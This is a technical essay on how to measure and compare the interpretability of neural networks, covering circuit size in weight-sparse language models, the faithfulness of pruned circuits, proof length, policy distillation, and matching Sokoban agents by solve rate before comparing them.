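To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues gave every node an on/off switch. A node was a neuron, an attention channel, or a single channel through which a layer reads from or writes to the model's main stream of activations. A learning algorithm set the switches to minimize a combination of the task loss and the number of active nodes. Inactive nodes stayed at their mean activation over the pretraining data. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect two active nodes, and took the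 geometric mean over the 20 tasks.

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss, and the ratio was about the same across a range of target losses. Removing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged the sparse model's performance, which shows that the model needed them.

Gao and colleagues used the same tasks, target losses and pruning method for both models. They tuned the pruning settings separately for each model and task, with 256 runs each time. This is fairer than using the same settings for both models, since early runs gave poor results and later ones were much better. But they did not hold training compute equal, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable capability. Equal pretraining loss also doesn't guarantee that the models were equally good at each of the 20 tasks before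 pruning.

Counting edges also favours the sparse model. If 20 active neurons read from 50 active channels, a dense model has 1,000 edges between them, while a model with one nonzero weight in 100 would have about 10 if those weights were spread at random. The pruning method removes nodes but not individual edges, so the dense circuit keeps every connection between its active nodes, however weak. Part of the 16-fold difference may therefore come from the unit of measurement. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. Doing so might narrow the gap.

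Counting nodes can give a different result. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that circuits took up a larger share of the nodes in vision transformers pruned after training than in the dense originals.

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, so they also worked out three of the sparse circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about one researcher-day. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so the nine-edge explanation covers only what they do in this task.

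A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did make these mistakes, as did dense models of similar capability, which is strong evidence for the explanation. However, Gao and colleagues did not report similar work on the dense circuits, so we can't infer from the 16-fold difference in edges how much longer a person would need to understand a dense circuit.

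### Are the small circuits faithful?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with one dense and three sparse two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks, this time counted in nodes. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

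Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their means. The "he" or "she" circuit had about 10 nodes with zero ablation and about 100 with mean ablation. Switching ablation methods can therefore change the measured length by roughly a factor of ten, which is nearly as large as the difference Gao and colleagues found between sparse and dense models.

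The rest of Drori's experiments tested whether the circuits describe what the full model does. In one, the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Neither answer makes sense in the sentences, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The nonsense task was harder than the real one, which needed about 10 nodes, but a faithful method should not find a mechanism for it.

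Other circuits worked differently from the full model. One attention head focused on the person's name in the full model but attended equally to every word in the pruned model. The circuit succeeded only because its remaining nodes responded to little except names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one.

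Drori also pruned a model 100 times on sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit could solve these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These strategies give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second strategy. Many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss produced a circuit that used the second strategy and failed on nearly all same-gender sentences.

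One cause may be layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size. Removing most nodes shrinks the activations, so normalization amplifies the few that remain. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger, and they generalized better in one model but worse in another.

One commenter on the post, who had run similar experiments, was surprised by the ablation result because they had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. They also called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour very crisp. Another commenter had seen similar problems with a different method and suggested letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove. A circuit would then have to work whether or not those nodes were present, so it could not depend on a lucky combination of removals.

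Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits are not fully faithful. They argued that mean ablation is unlikely to overstate interpretability, because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. The nonsense task weakens this argument, since a search over thousands of nodes can find the rare combinations that help. But Drori used zero ablation rather than mean ablation, so these experiments don't show directly that Gao and colleagues' circuits are unfaithful. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under a stricter test.

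Researchers who compare circuit sizes in agents could use a nonsense task as a control. For example, they could prune each Sokoban agent to move left whenever the full agent would move up, and so on for the other directions. If a small circuit could do this in the ResNet but not in the DRC, a small circuit for normal play would be weaker evidence about the ResNet than about the DRC.

### Proof length

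*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program uses the worst case. Because the minimum is proved, a lucky choice of ablation can't inflate it. The paper measures the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation.

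Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The table gives averages for three of their 102 proof strategies:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input and requires no understanding of it. The cubic proof uses the network's structure to show that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five points. The sub-cubic proof also relies on the researchers' finding that the weights make the network attend most to the largest number and copy it. It is another 16 times shorter, but guarantees much less.

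To compare two architectures, researchers could fix the length of the proof and compare the guarantees. Gross and colleagues did something similar with different training runs of one architecture. Some of their proofs simplify the network's attention to a single pattern. The guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention was closer to that pattern, even when the proofs were equally long. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. All the networks were almost perfectly accurate, so differences in skill can explain little of that variation.

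The method has trouble with networks with many steps. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. This would affect both Sokoban agents, but probably the DRC more, because worst-case errors in its memory could keep growing throughout an episode. The DRC might therefore need a longer proof just because it has memory, even if people found its plan easier to read.

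### Programs that imitate an agent

Another way to measure length is to train a simpler program to copy an agent (distillation) and measure that program's length. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* for agents that play Atari games, control simulated robots or solve simpler control problems. They produced about 40,000 imitations in the form of linear formulas, decision trees, trees that branch on weighted sums, and small neural networks.

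Each imitation was rewritten as plain Python, with every operation written out in order. The program's size in bytes stood for the work of reading all of it, and the time it took to choose an action stood for the work of following one decision. The rewriting was necessary because imitations of the same type had almost the same scores in their original form, even when their parameter counts differed greatly.

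Decision trees were more interpretable than neural networks when Kohler and colleagues measured interpretability by time, because each decision follows only one path through the tree. When they measured it by size, neural networks could be more interpretable than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type of program was best on every task. A neural network gave the best balance of reward and interpretability in LunarLander, and a tree did in Pong. In Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each state, none of the imitations reached the score that counts as solving the game, so L(e) has no measured value for that score and this vocabulary.

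Distillation measures the complexity of an agent's behaviour and ignores its internal structure. It would produce the same program for both of the skull networks that Kumar and colleagues compared, although one was much easier to understand. For DRC(3,3) and the ResNet, the size of a distilled program could still be a useful baseline. If the DRC's play required a longer program, we should expect an explanation of its internals to be longer too.

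Kohler and colleagues' programs choose an action from the current state alone, so they could not fully reproduce the DRC, which also uses its memory. A fair imitation would need memory too, which would make it longer.

### The path-channel account of the DRC

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the most detailed explanation of a Sokoban agent. According to the paper, DRC(3,3) begins a plan by activating channels next to the boxes and targets. Its convolutional kernels then extend these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Paths tend to continue straight because the kernels for turning are weaker. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase it so another path can replace it. If two paths compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other. Other channels then convert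 the finished plan into the agent's next move.

Several tests support this account. The researchers identified 59 of the agent's 96 channels as holding the plan. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of this gap, since erasing it from 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

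The researchers describe their work as advancing the frontier between the complexity of a network and the detail of its explanation. They note that explanations of large language models usually concern simpler algorithms, measured by the size of the causal graph, a diagram of the variables in an explanation and their effects on one another. A larger graph is an achievement by this standard because it means the researchers have explained more, but in a comparison based on L(e) it would make the network appear less interpretable. Graph sizes are therefore comparable only between equally complete explanations.

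The account of the DRC is incomplete. To simplify it, the researchers largely ignored the cell state, one of the two parts of each layer's memory. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each move lowered performance by 21%, so the shorter description omits information that affects performance. They also can't explain how the agent decides to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan. They list studying only the DRC as a limitation, and say that a convolutional ResNet may learn a different algorithm.

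### An equally complete account of the ResNet

Researchers can compare the lengths of the two explanations only once they have an explanation of the ResNet that passes the same tests as the other agent's. They would have to identify where the ResNet stores its plan, explain how its weights build and revise that plan, and predict the results of ablations and edits. They would then simplify each agent according to its explanation and check that both keep the same share of their original solve rates on the same levels.

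They would also need a rule for the parts they can't explain, because leaving these out would make a vague explanation look short. They could add the unexplained channels or weights to the total at full size, so that the length falls only when they find a simpler description that works. Gross and colleagues use a similar idea when they count the free parameters that a proof leaves unexplained.

Researchers also need a rule for counting repeated computation, because the DRC reuses its layers within a move and the ResNet does not. The DRC has an advantage if they count each kernel once, but not if they count every use. Reporting both counts would be best, since the first is closer to the work of learning how the agent operates and the second is closer to the work of tracing a single decision.

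Researcher effort is harder to equalize. For the path-channel account, people had to inspect 96 channels by hand, whereas the ResNet has 1,024 sets of activations of the same kind, almost 11 times as many. If researchers spent equal time on each agent, the ResNet's explanation would probably be less complete, but if they spent equal time on each channel, they would spend far more time on the ResNet. Equal total time seems the better choice because the purpose is to learn which agent people can understand more easily. Researchers should also record how complete each explanation is over time.

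Explanation length also depends on experience. Researchers have studied the DRC for years and know what to look for in it, so a newcomer's first month with the ResNet is not comparable with an expert's. Two teams new to both agents could each study both, in opposite orders, which would show how much the first analysis helps with the second.

Automation could reduce the dependence on individual skill. The path-channel researchers wrote a program that labels a channel if it predicts future movements well enough, and used it on four more DRCs. Measured against their hand labels, the program found the box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7%. Running it on the ResNet would take little effort, but it looks for single channels that track a direction. If the ResNet spreads each part of its plan over many channels, the program would miss much of the plan.

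## Comparing agents at equal solve rates

Skill can affect probe scores, ablation effects and explanation lengths. Capability matching is meant to control for this by comparing networks only at points where their solve rates agree within a stated margin. When it works, the comparison shows the effect of architecture at fixed capability. It fails if the solve rates aren't really equal, or if whatever made them equal also changed the representations.

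### Equal training doesn't mean equal skill

Researchars often train every agent for the same number of steps. This can show which one learns faster, but it doesn't control for skill, and the result depends on when training stops. Guez and colleagues found that a plain convolutional network solved 25% of unfiltered Sokoban levels after 20 million steps, while a ResNet solved 14%. After a billion steps, the ResNet solved 96% and the convolutional network 92%. When Bush and colleagues trained two variants of the DRC for 100 million steps each, DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen levels and DRC(1,9) solved 84.9%.

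The same problem affects the comparison of five CoinRun agents in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025). Pandev trained each agent for one million steps on ten levels. DQN learns the value of each action, while PPO adjusts its choices directly. ICM and RND add a curiosity bonus for situations that a helper network predicts badly. The fifth agent combines PPO, RND and a transformer.

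Pandev did not compare the agents at equal performance. DQN's reward stayed low throughout training, while PPO and the transformer agent earned the most. DQN also came last on all four main interpretability scores, which could reflect its poor play. But skill can't explain the whole ranking, because PPO came second to last on the same scores. The transformer agent scored slightly better than RND alone, and Pandev concludes that transformers improve attention and abstraction. However, the transformer agent also earned more reward than RND, so the comparison can't show what the transformer contributed at equal skill.

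Three of the four scores come from a separate network that Pandev trained on the frames each agent saw, not from the agents' own activations. They measure how varied that network's codes were and how neatly they clustered. An agent that dies early sees little of a level, so these scores depend on where the agent went. Matching the agents' skill would make the frames more alike, but the scores still wouldn't measure what the agents represent.

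### Ways to match agents

Researchers can equalize skill in several ways, and each leaves something else free to vary:

| Method | What it holds fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Choose checkpoints | Solve rate on one level set | Training length, learning rate, skill on other levels |
| Adjust training | Solve rate at the end of training | Whatever the researchers adjusted |
| Analyse only levels that both agents solve | Success on those levels | General skill, routes taken |
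| Adjust scores statistically | Solve rate, if the model is right | Anything the model leaves out |
| Train both networks to imitate one policy | The moves they learn to copy | Accuracy on new levels |
| Give the stronger agent harder levels | Success rate | The levels |

Choosing checkpoints takes the least compute because it needs no new training, but the checkpoints may come from different stages of a run. Taufeeque and colleagues steadily lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, from 4 × 10⁻⁴ at the start to 4 × 10⁻⁶ after two billion steps. At 500 million steps, the DRC's learning rate is therefore about 75 times that of the finished ResNet, and its weights are still changing quickly.

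Researchers could avoid this mismatch by planning a shorter DRC run, in which the learning rate reaches its minimum just as the agent reaches the target solve rate. Finding the right length would take a few trial runs. They could also limit the DRC's solve rate by training it on fewer levels, but the CoinRun diversity study suggests that this would make its features less readable.

Restricting the analysis to levels that both agents solve removes the repetitive cycles that follow a failure. The levels that both the finished DRC(3,3) and the finished ResNet solve make up between 36.0% and 59.4% of the medium levels, depending on how the agents' failures overlap. The DRC is still the stronger player, and the restriction probably makes the ResNet look better than it is, because failures often reflect bad plans and more of the ResNet's failures are removed. The agents may also take different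 routes through a level that both solve. Keeping only levels where they push the boxes along the same squares would give the probes nearly identical labels, but would leave even fewer levels.

Statistical adjustment fits the earlier linear model of the interpretability score, M = aA + bC plus a constant, to many checkpoints. The coefficient a estimates the effect of architecture at fixed skill. This works best where the two agents' solve rates overlap. At the four stages of training that Taufeeque and colleagues list, the ResNet's solve rate on medium levels runs from 18.6% to 59.4% and the DRC's from 47.9% to 76.6%. These ranges overlap only between 47.9% and 59.4%. Outside the overlap, only one of the two architectures has been observed at a given solve rate, so the other's score has to be extrapolated from the fitted model.

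Another approach is to train both networks to imitate the same behaviour. If they learn it perfectly, plan probes have the same labels for both. Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) to copy an expert's moves, though they were testing generalization rather than interpretability. On small datasets the two networks had similar training errors, but DRC(3,3) predicted the expert's moves better on new levels, so imitation had equalized their behaviour only on the training levels.

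Both networks must also be able to copy the expert. A ResNet that always takes its most probable move can't copy a DRC's pacing in circles, because it has no memory and would never stop. Optimal solutions from a search program avoid this problem, and Taufeeque and colleagues have released such solutions for Boxoban levels. But networks that learn by imitation may store plans differently from networks that learn from reward, so the result might not apply to ordinary agents.

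Brain imaging studies can give the stronger group a harder task. *Motor co-activation in siblings of patients with juvenile myoclonic epilepsy* compared the siblings on an easier memory task with a control group on a harder one, because the two groups' accuracy was then comparable. This approach works poorly for Sokoban probes, because F1 depends on the difficulty of the levels.

### Matched pairs in Sokoban

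Taufeeque and colleagues give solve rates for the ResNet and DRC(3,3) at four points in training:

| Training steps | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

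Two pairs of ResNet and DRC checkpoints have identical solve rates on unfiltered levels. The ResNet at two billion steps and the DRC at 500 million both solve 97.9%, but on medium levels the DRC solves 66.6% and the ResNet 59.4%. The ResNet at one billion steps and the DRC at 100 million both solve 95.4%, and their rates on medium levels are also close, at 50.0% for the ResNet and 47.9% for the DRC. These pairs were picked out from the table, and Taufeeque and colleagues did not compare the agents' interpretability for either pair.

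The seven-point gap in the first pair may come from measurement. As solve rates on unfiltered levels rise from 95.4% to 97.9%, each extra point comes with about four extra points on medium levels for the ResNet and seven to eight for the DRC. A test on 1,000 levels can easily miss an advantage of about one point for the DRC on unfiltered levels, and an advantage of that size could explain the whole gap. The medium set's bias against memoryless agents could also contribute, although the ResNet is slightly ahead on medium levels in the second pair.

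Taufeeque and colleagues found that ResNet and DRC checkpoints that perform similarly on easier level sets also perform similarly on harder ones. DRC(1,1) was a slight exception and did consistently worse. If it were matched with another agent on unfiltered levels alone, DRC(1,1) would probably be the weaker planner.

Matching on medium levels would produce a better pair than either of those in the table. Based on interpolation between the table's rows, DRC(3,3) should reach the finished ResNet's medium-level solve rate of 59.4% after roughly 300 million steps, when it would solve about 97% of unfiltered levels. The ResNet result is already available, because the box-direction F1 of 84.5% comes from the finished ResNet on medium levels. Researchers would still need to find the matching DRC checkpoint, confirm its solve rate and fit a probe to it using the same levels and method.

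Agents with equal solve rates can still play differently. In the 95.4% pair, the average reward on unfiltered levels is 9.75 for the ResNet and 9.58 for the DRC. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, so the difference is equivalent to about two moves per level. The DRC may pace more, or it may place fewer boxes on the levels it fails. A matched comparison should also report solution lengths, because more wandering makes the labels harder for a plan probe to predict.

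### How close is close enough

A solve rate on a sample of levels is an estimate of the rate on all levels of that kind. If an agent solves a share p of n levels, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a 95.4% solve rate on 1,000 levels is 0.66 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.3 points either way. For the difference between two such agents, the interval extends about 1.8 points either way if their failures are independent. Testing both agents on the same levels narrows this interval if they tend to fail on the same ones. For example, if each agent fails 46 levels and 30 of those are the same, the interval extends about 1.1 points either way.

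The medium set has 50,000 levels, so its sampling error is about 0.4 points, and the 2.1-point gap between 50.0% and 47.9% is almost certainly real. It may still be too small to matter, which a significance test can't determine. It is also a mistake to treat a gap as absent because it isn't significant. In the epilepsy study, median accuracy was 77% for the siblings and 88% for the controls, with a p-value of 0.347. The researchers called this comparable, but a test on a small group can easily miss a real difference of 11 points.

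An equivalence margin deals with both mistakes. Before looking at the results, researchers choose the largest difference in solve rate, δ, that they are willing to ignore. They then call two agents matched only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. They usually use a 90% interval, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. If we treat the failures as independent, the interval for the pair at 95.4% runs from −1.5 to +1.5 points, so the pair counts as matched with a margin of two points but not with a margin of one.

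More levels would settle the matter. Using all 100,000 of Boxoban's unfiltered validation levels would narrow the interval to about 0.15 points either way.

The margin should depend on how strongly skill affects the interpretability score. If each point of solve rate adds half a point of F1, a two-point margin allows a one-point difference in F1 from skill alone. That would be more than half of the 1.9-point gap between the published scores for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet. The half-point figure is hypothetical, and researchers would have to estimate the real one from several checkpoints of the same agent.

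### Lucky checkpoints and lucky runs

Choosing checkpoints because their measured solve rates match introduces a further error, regression to the mean. A measured rate depends partly on luck, so selecting for a particular rate tends to pick checkpoints that scored closer to it by chance. If most of the ResNet candidates are below the target and most of the DRC candidates are above it, the chosen ResNet will usually be a little worse than its measured rate suggests, and the chosen DRC a little better.

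An example with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. Let the true solve rates of the ResNet candidates average 94% and those of the DRC candidates 97%, each with a standard deviation of one point, and let the measurement error be 0.66 points. The best estimate of a checkpoint's true rate is

average + λ(measured − average), with λ = 1² / (1² + 0.66²) ≈ 0.70.

A ResNet and a DRC that both have a measured solve rate of 95.4% then have expected true rates of about 95.0% and 95.9%, so the selection hides a gap of almost one point.

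The remedy is to choose the checkpoints on one set of levels and measure their solve rates again on another. Repeating the first set won't help if the agents always take their most probable move, because they will play every level exactly as before.

Matching human participants carries the same risk, since it picks the best performers from one group and the worst from the other. In *Contrasting neurofunctional correlates of face- and visuospatial-processing in children and adolescents*, participants with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, were less accurate than typically developing participants on all four tasks, scoring 62.1% against 86.7% on one based on Tetris. The researchers repeated their analysis on individually matched subgroups and found largely the same differences in brain activity. The matched and original results correlated at between 0.77 and 0.90 across the four tasks.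 Some of that agreement is automatic because the subgroups came from the original sample, but the result shows that a group difference can survive matching.

Differences between training runs are a larger concern than sampling error, and testing on more levels does not reduce them. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five copies of each architecture from different random seeds, but the solve rates in the table are for the copies they picked for closer study. A claim about architectures needs several matched pairs. If the F1 scores of copies with the same architecture had a standard deviation of three points (again an invented figure), five copies of each would give a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points for the difference between architectures, which is too wide to detect a gap of 1.9.

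### Ceiling effects

Solve rates are a poor measure of relative skill when every agent is close to 100%. In the CoinRun diversity study, all the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, and the best and worst were 0.6 percentage points apart. They completed between 62% and 99% of unseen levels. The two agents trained on 100 levels were the best on their training levels and among the worst on new ones. Matching agents by solve rate on training levels would have treated those that had memorized their levels as equal in skill to those that had learned to play the game.

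The Sokoban table contains a milder case. Between one and two billion steps, DRC(3,3) improves from 99.2% to 99.3% on unfiltered levels, but from 70.4% to 76.6% on medium levels. Researchers should match agents on levels that are hard enough to separate them and that neither agent trained on. When Guez and colleagues trained agents on only 10,000 levels, the gap between training and test levels was 6.5 points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 points for DRC(1,1).

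A margin in percentage points is also misleading when solve rates are near 100%. Solve rates of 97.9% and 99.3% differ by only 1.4 points, but the first agent fails three times as often as the second. A margin on the ratio of failure rates would reveal this difference.

### Objections to matching

Some of an architecture's benefit to interpretability may come through skill, and matching agents on solve rate removes that part. This is a problem only for someone who needs the total effect, such as a team choosing which architecture to train to completion. Reporting results for both the finished and the matched agents gives the total effect and the effect at equal skill. In the simple linear model, the difference between the two is the part that comes through skill.

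Matching can also pair a fully trained agent with a partly trained one. The DRC that solves 95.4% of levels is at 100 million steps, 5% of the way through its training. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the benefit from thinking steps mostly appears within the first 70 million training steps and keeps growing until about 200 million, so this agent may still be learning to plan. The problem is worse when the skill gap is larger. Guez and colleagues' agent with ordinary LSTM layers solved 74% of levels after a billion steps, a rate that DRC(3,3) had passed by 20 million. Matching those two would mean studying a DRC from the first 2% of its training.

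Immaturity matters less once the interpretability score has stopped changing. Bush and colleagues fitted new probes to their DRC(3,3) every million steps for the first 50 million. Most of the rise in F1 came early, but at 50 million steps the scores were still somewhat below those of the finished agent. The finished agent's probes were trained on three times as many episodes, which may explain a little of the gap. A DRC from 300 million steps should be much less affected, and a shorter run with its own complete learning-rate schedule would be even safer.

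The most serious objection is that matching can create a bias that wasn't there before. Training length affects skill, and it may also affect representations directly. Once researchers insist on equal skill, the architecture that learns faster must have trained for less time. To see the result, let T be training length and suppose that

C = gA + hT

M = aA + bC + dT.

Here g is the skill that recurrence adds, h is the skill that each unit of training adds, and d is the direct effect of training on the score. Equal skill requires the DRC's training to be shorter by g/h. The difference in score between the matched agents is then

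a − dg/h

instead of a. Comparing the agents after equal training gives a + bg, which is no better if the aim is to find a.

For the pair at 95.4%, the tenfold difference in training length is about 3.3 doublings. If each doubling adds one point of F1 at fixed skill, matching lowers the DRC's score by 3.3 points relative to the ResNet's. If longer training makes plans harder to read, the bias favours the DRC instead. Nobody has measured d for Sokoban agents, and the available hints conflict. Bush and colleagues' scores rose during training, but so did the agent's skill. The readability of an image classifier, however, fell over most of its training. The same question applies to the sparse language models that Gao and colleagues matched to dense ones on pretraining loss, because the sparse models needed far more compute to reach that loss.

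Luck in training can have the same effect. If some random starting weights lead to both better play and tidier plans, matching will tend to select lucky ResNets and unlucky DRCs, and the ResNets will look tidier for reasons unrelated to memory. Unlike training length, a run's luck isn't recorded. Matching the average solve rates of groups of runs, instead of picking individual runs with equal solve rates, reduces this bias.

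Adding training length to the statistical adjustment won't solve the problem if there is only one run of each architecture, because skill and training length rise together during a run and the fit can't separate b from d. Researchers need runs that reach the same skill after different amounts of training. They could train copies of the DRC with different learning rates, so that some reach 59.4% on medium levels much sooner than others, and then compare their F1 scores at that solve rate. Similar scores would suggest that training length has little direct effect at that level of skill. The learning rate might itself affect representations, so the test would be worth repeating with a different variable, such as batch size.

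## Sweeping model size and comparing whole curves

Comparing a matched pair of agents shows the effect of architecture at only one solve rate, and the effect may differ at another. The result can also depend on which model sizes the researchers chose. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports an example from Pythia language models, using probes that read a pairing stated earlier in the text. On the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, the probes ended up barely better than chance. From one billion parameters upwards, their accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.71 at every size. Size would therefore seem to matter a great deal for readability in a comparison of the 410-million and one-billion models, but hardly at all in a comparison of two of the larger models.

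In a sweep, researchers train several sizes of each architecture, using several random seeds per size, and plot every agent's interpretability score against its solve rate. They then compare the architectures at the solve rates both curves cover.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers train three sizes of architecture A and three of architecture B, and score each with a probe. All the numbers are invented:

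| Solve rate | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | no agent | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 75% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.86 | no agent |

At 60% and at 75%, the two solve rates that both architectures reach, B scores 0.02 higher than A. A looks more interpretable on average, with a score of 0.78 against 0.73, only because its agents solve more levels. They solve 75% on average, against about 62% for B, and each extra point of solve rate comes with roughly 0.005 of score. The 13-point difference in solve rate therefore raises A's average by about 0.07 relative to B's, which outweighs B's 0.02 lead and puts A 0.05 ahead.

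With more sizes, researchers can fit a curve to each architecture and average the gap over the range of solve rates that both cover, from c₁ to c₂:

gap = 1/(c₂ − c₁) · ∫ [M_B(c) − M_A(c)] dc.

M_A(c) and M_B(c) are the fitted scores of architectures A and B at solve rate c. Here both curves cover solve rates from 60% to 75%, and drawing straight lines between the points gives a gap of 0.02 between the curves throughout that range.

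A gap this small could easily be due to chance. If scores for copies of the same agent had a standard deviation of 0.03, five copies at each size would give a 95% interval of about ±0.03 for the average gap at the two shared solve rates. Ten copies would narrow it to about ±0.02. Neither interval allows for errors in the solve rates.

Researchers sometimes compare frontiers instead of average curves. A frontier is the best interpretability score reachable at each level of capability. This comparison suits a team that can train many agents and keep the best one, but it favours the architecture with more training runs. With the same standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 20 runs would score about 0.02 higher on average than the best of five, which is as large as B's lead. A fair comparison of frontiers therefore needs the same number of runs for each architecture.

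Agents with equal capability in a sweep can still differ in size. In the example, A's smallest agent and B's middle-sized agent both solve 60% of levels. If size affects readability directly, perhaps because a wider network can represent its features more separately, part of the gap at 60% comes from size. Training length causes the same kind of bias in a matched pair. Researchers can estimate both effects by varying size and training length separately.

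### When the curves cross or don't overlap

Suppose instead that A leads by 0.04 at a solve rate of 60% and trails by 0.06 at 90%. If the gap changes steadily, the curves cross at 72%. Neither architecture is more interpretable in general, and a team should choose according to the solve rate it needs. Averaging the gap over the whole range would give B a lead of 0.01 and hide the larger differences at both ends.

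If every A agent solves more than 80% of levels and every B agent solves less than 70%, the sweep contains no comparison at equal skill. Extrapolating the curves to a shared skill level is risky. The Pythia probes went from near chance to a plateau between two neighbouring sizes, and a line through the two smallest models would not have predicted the change. It is better to train smaller versions of A and larger versions of B. If B never gets past 70% at any size that is practical to train, its readability at 80% matters little in practice.

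### Sparsity and width in language models

Gao and colleagues, whose weight-sparse transformers had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar loss, also ran a sweep. They plotted circuit size against pretraining loss, so lower is better on both axes. They varied the number of nonzero weights and, separately, the total number of weights, which they increased by widening the model without adding layers:

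| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |

Changing a model's sparsity while keeping its total size fixed trades capability against interpretability, moving the model along the frontier. Increasing the total size improves the frontier. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider model with the same number of connections has more possible places for them and fewer connections per neuron. They also varied the share of neurons that could be active at once. Some restriction helped, but too much gave a worse combination of loss and circuit size.

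The improvement may not continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues say that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable is still challenging, so the sweep covers only small models.

The trade-off also depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues tested how much a circuit's performance dropped when each node could take only two values. A node that works like an on/off switch is simpler to explain than one whose exact value matters. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, although the results were very noisy. Sparser models therefore looked more interpretable by circuit size but less interpretable by this test. Sweeping model size shows how a score varies with capability, but researchers still have to choose the score.

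### Models with a built-in concept module

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a larger sweep, over three orders of magnitude of training compute. They work at Guide Labs, which develops interpretable models and so has a commercial interest in showing that such models scale well.

The sweep covers four families of language models. Two are ordinary transformers, one that predicts the next piece of text and one that fills in masked pieces (a diffusion model). The other two add a concept module just before the output layer. The module splits the model's hidden state h into three parts:

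h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts the model learns without names, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the model's score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

For each family, Madsen and colleagues chose four compute budgets and trained four to six model sizes at each, giving smaller models more text. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the lowest achievable loss, L*, and then fitted L* against compute C:

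L*(C) = a · C^α.

| Family | α without the module | α with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Next-piece prediction | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Madsen and colleagues call the module's effect a small, fixed offset and conclude that the penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale. But the offset is in the exponent α, and different exponents mean that the gap in loss changes with compute. According to these fits, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss of models with the module, relative to that of plain models, by about 7% for next-piece prediction and 12% for diffusion. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the smallest models exaggerate this trend. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million parameters but only about 4% in one with 8 billion, so the penalty is far larger for small models. The results are good evidence that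 the penalty in loss did not grow over the range tested, but they do not establish that it is constant.

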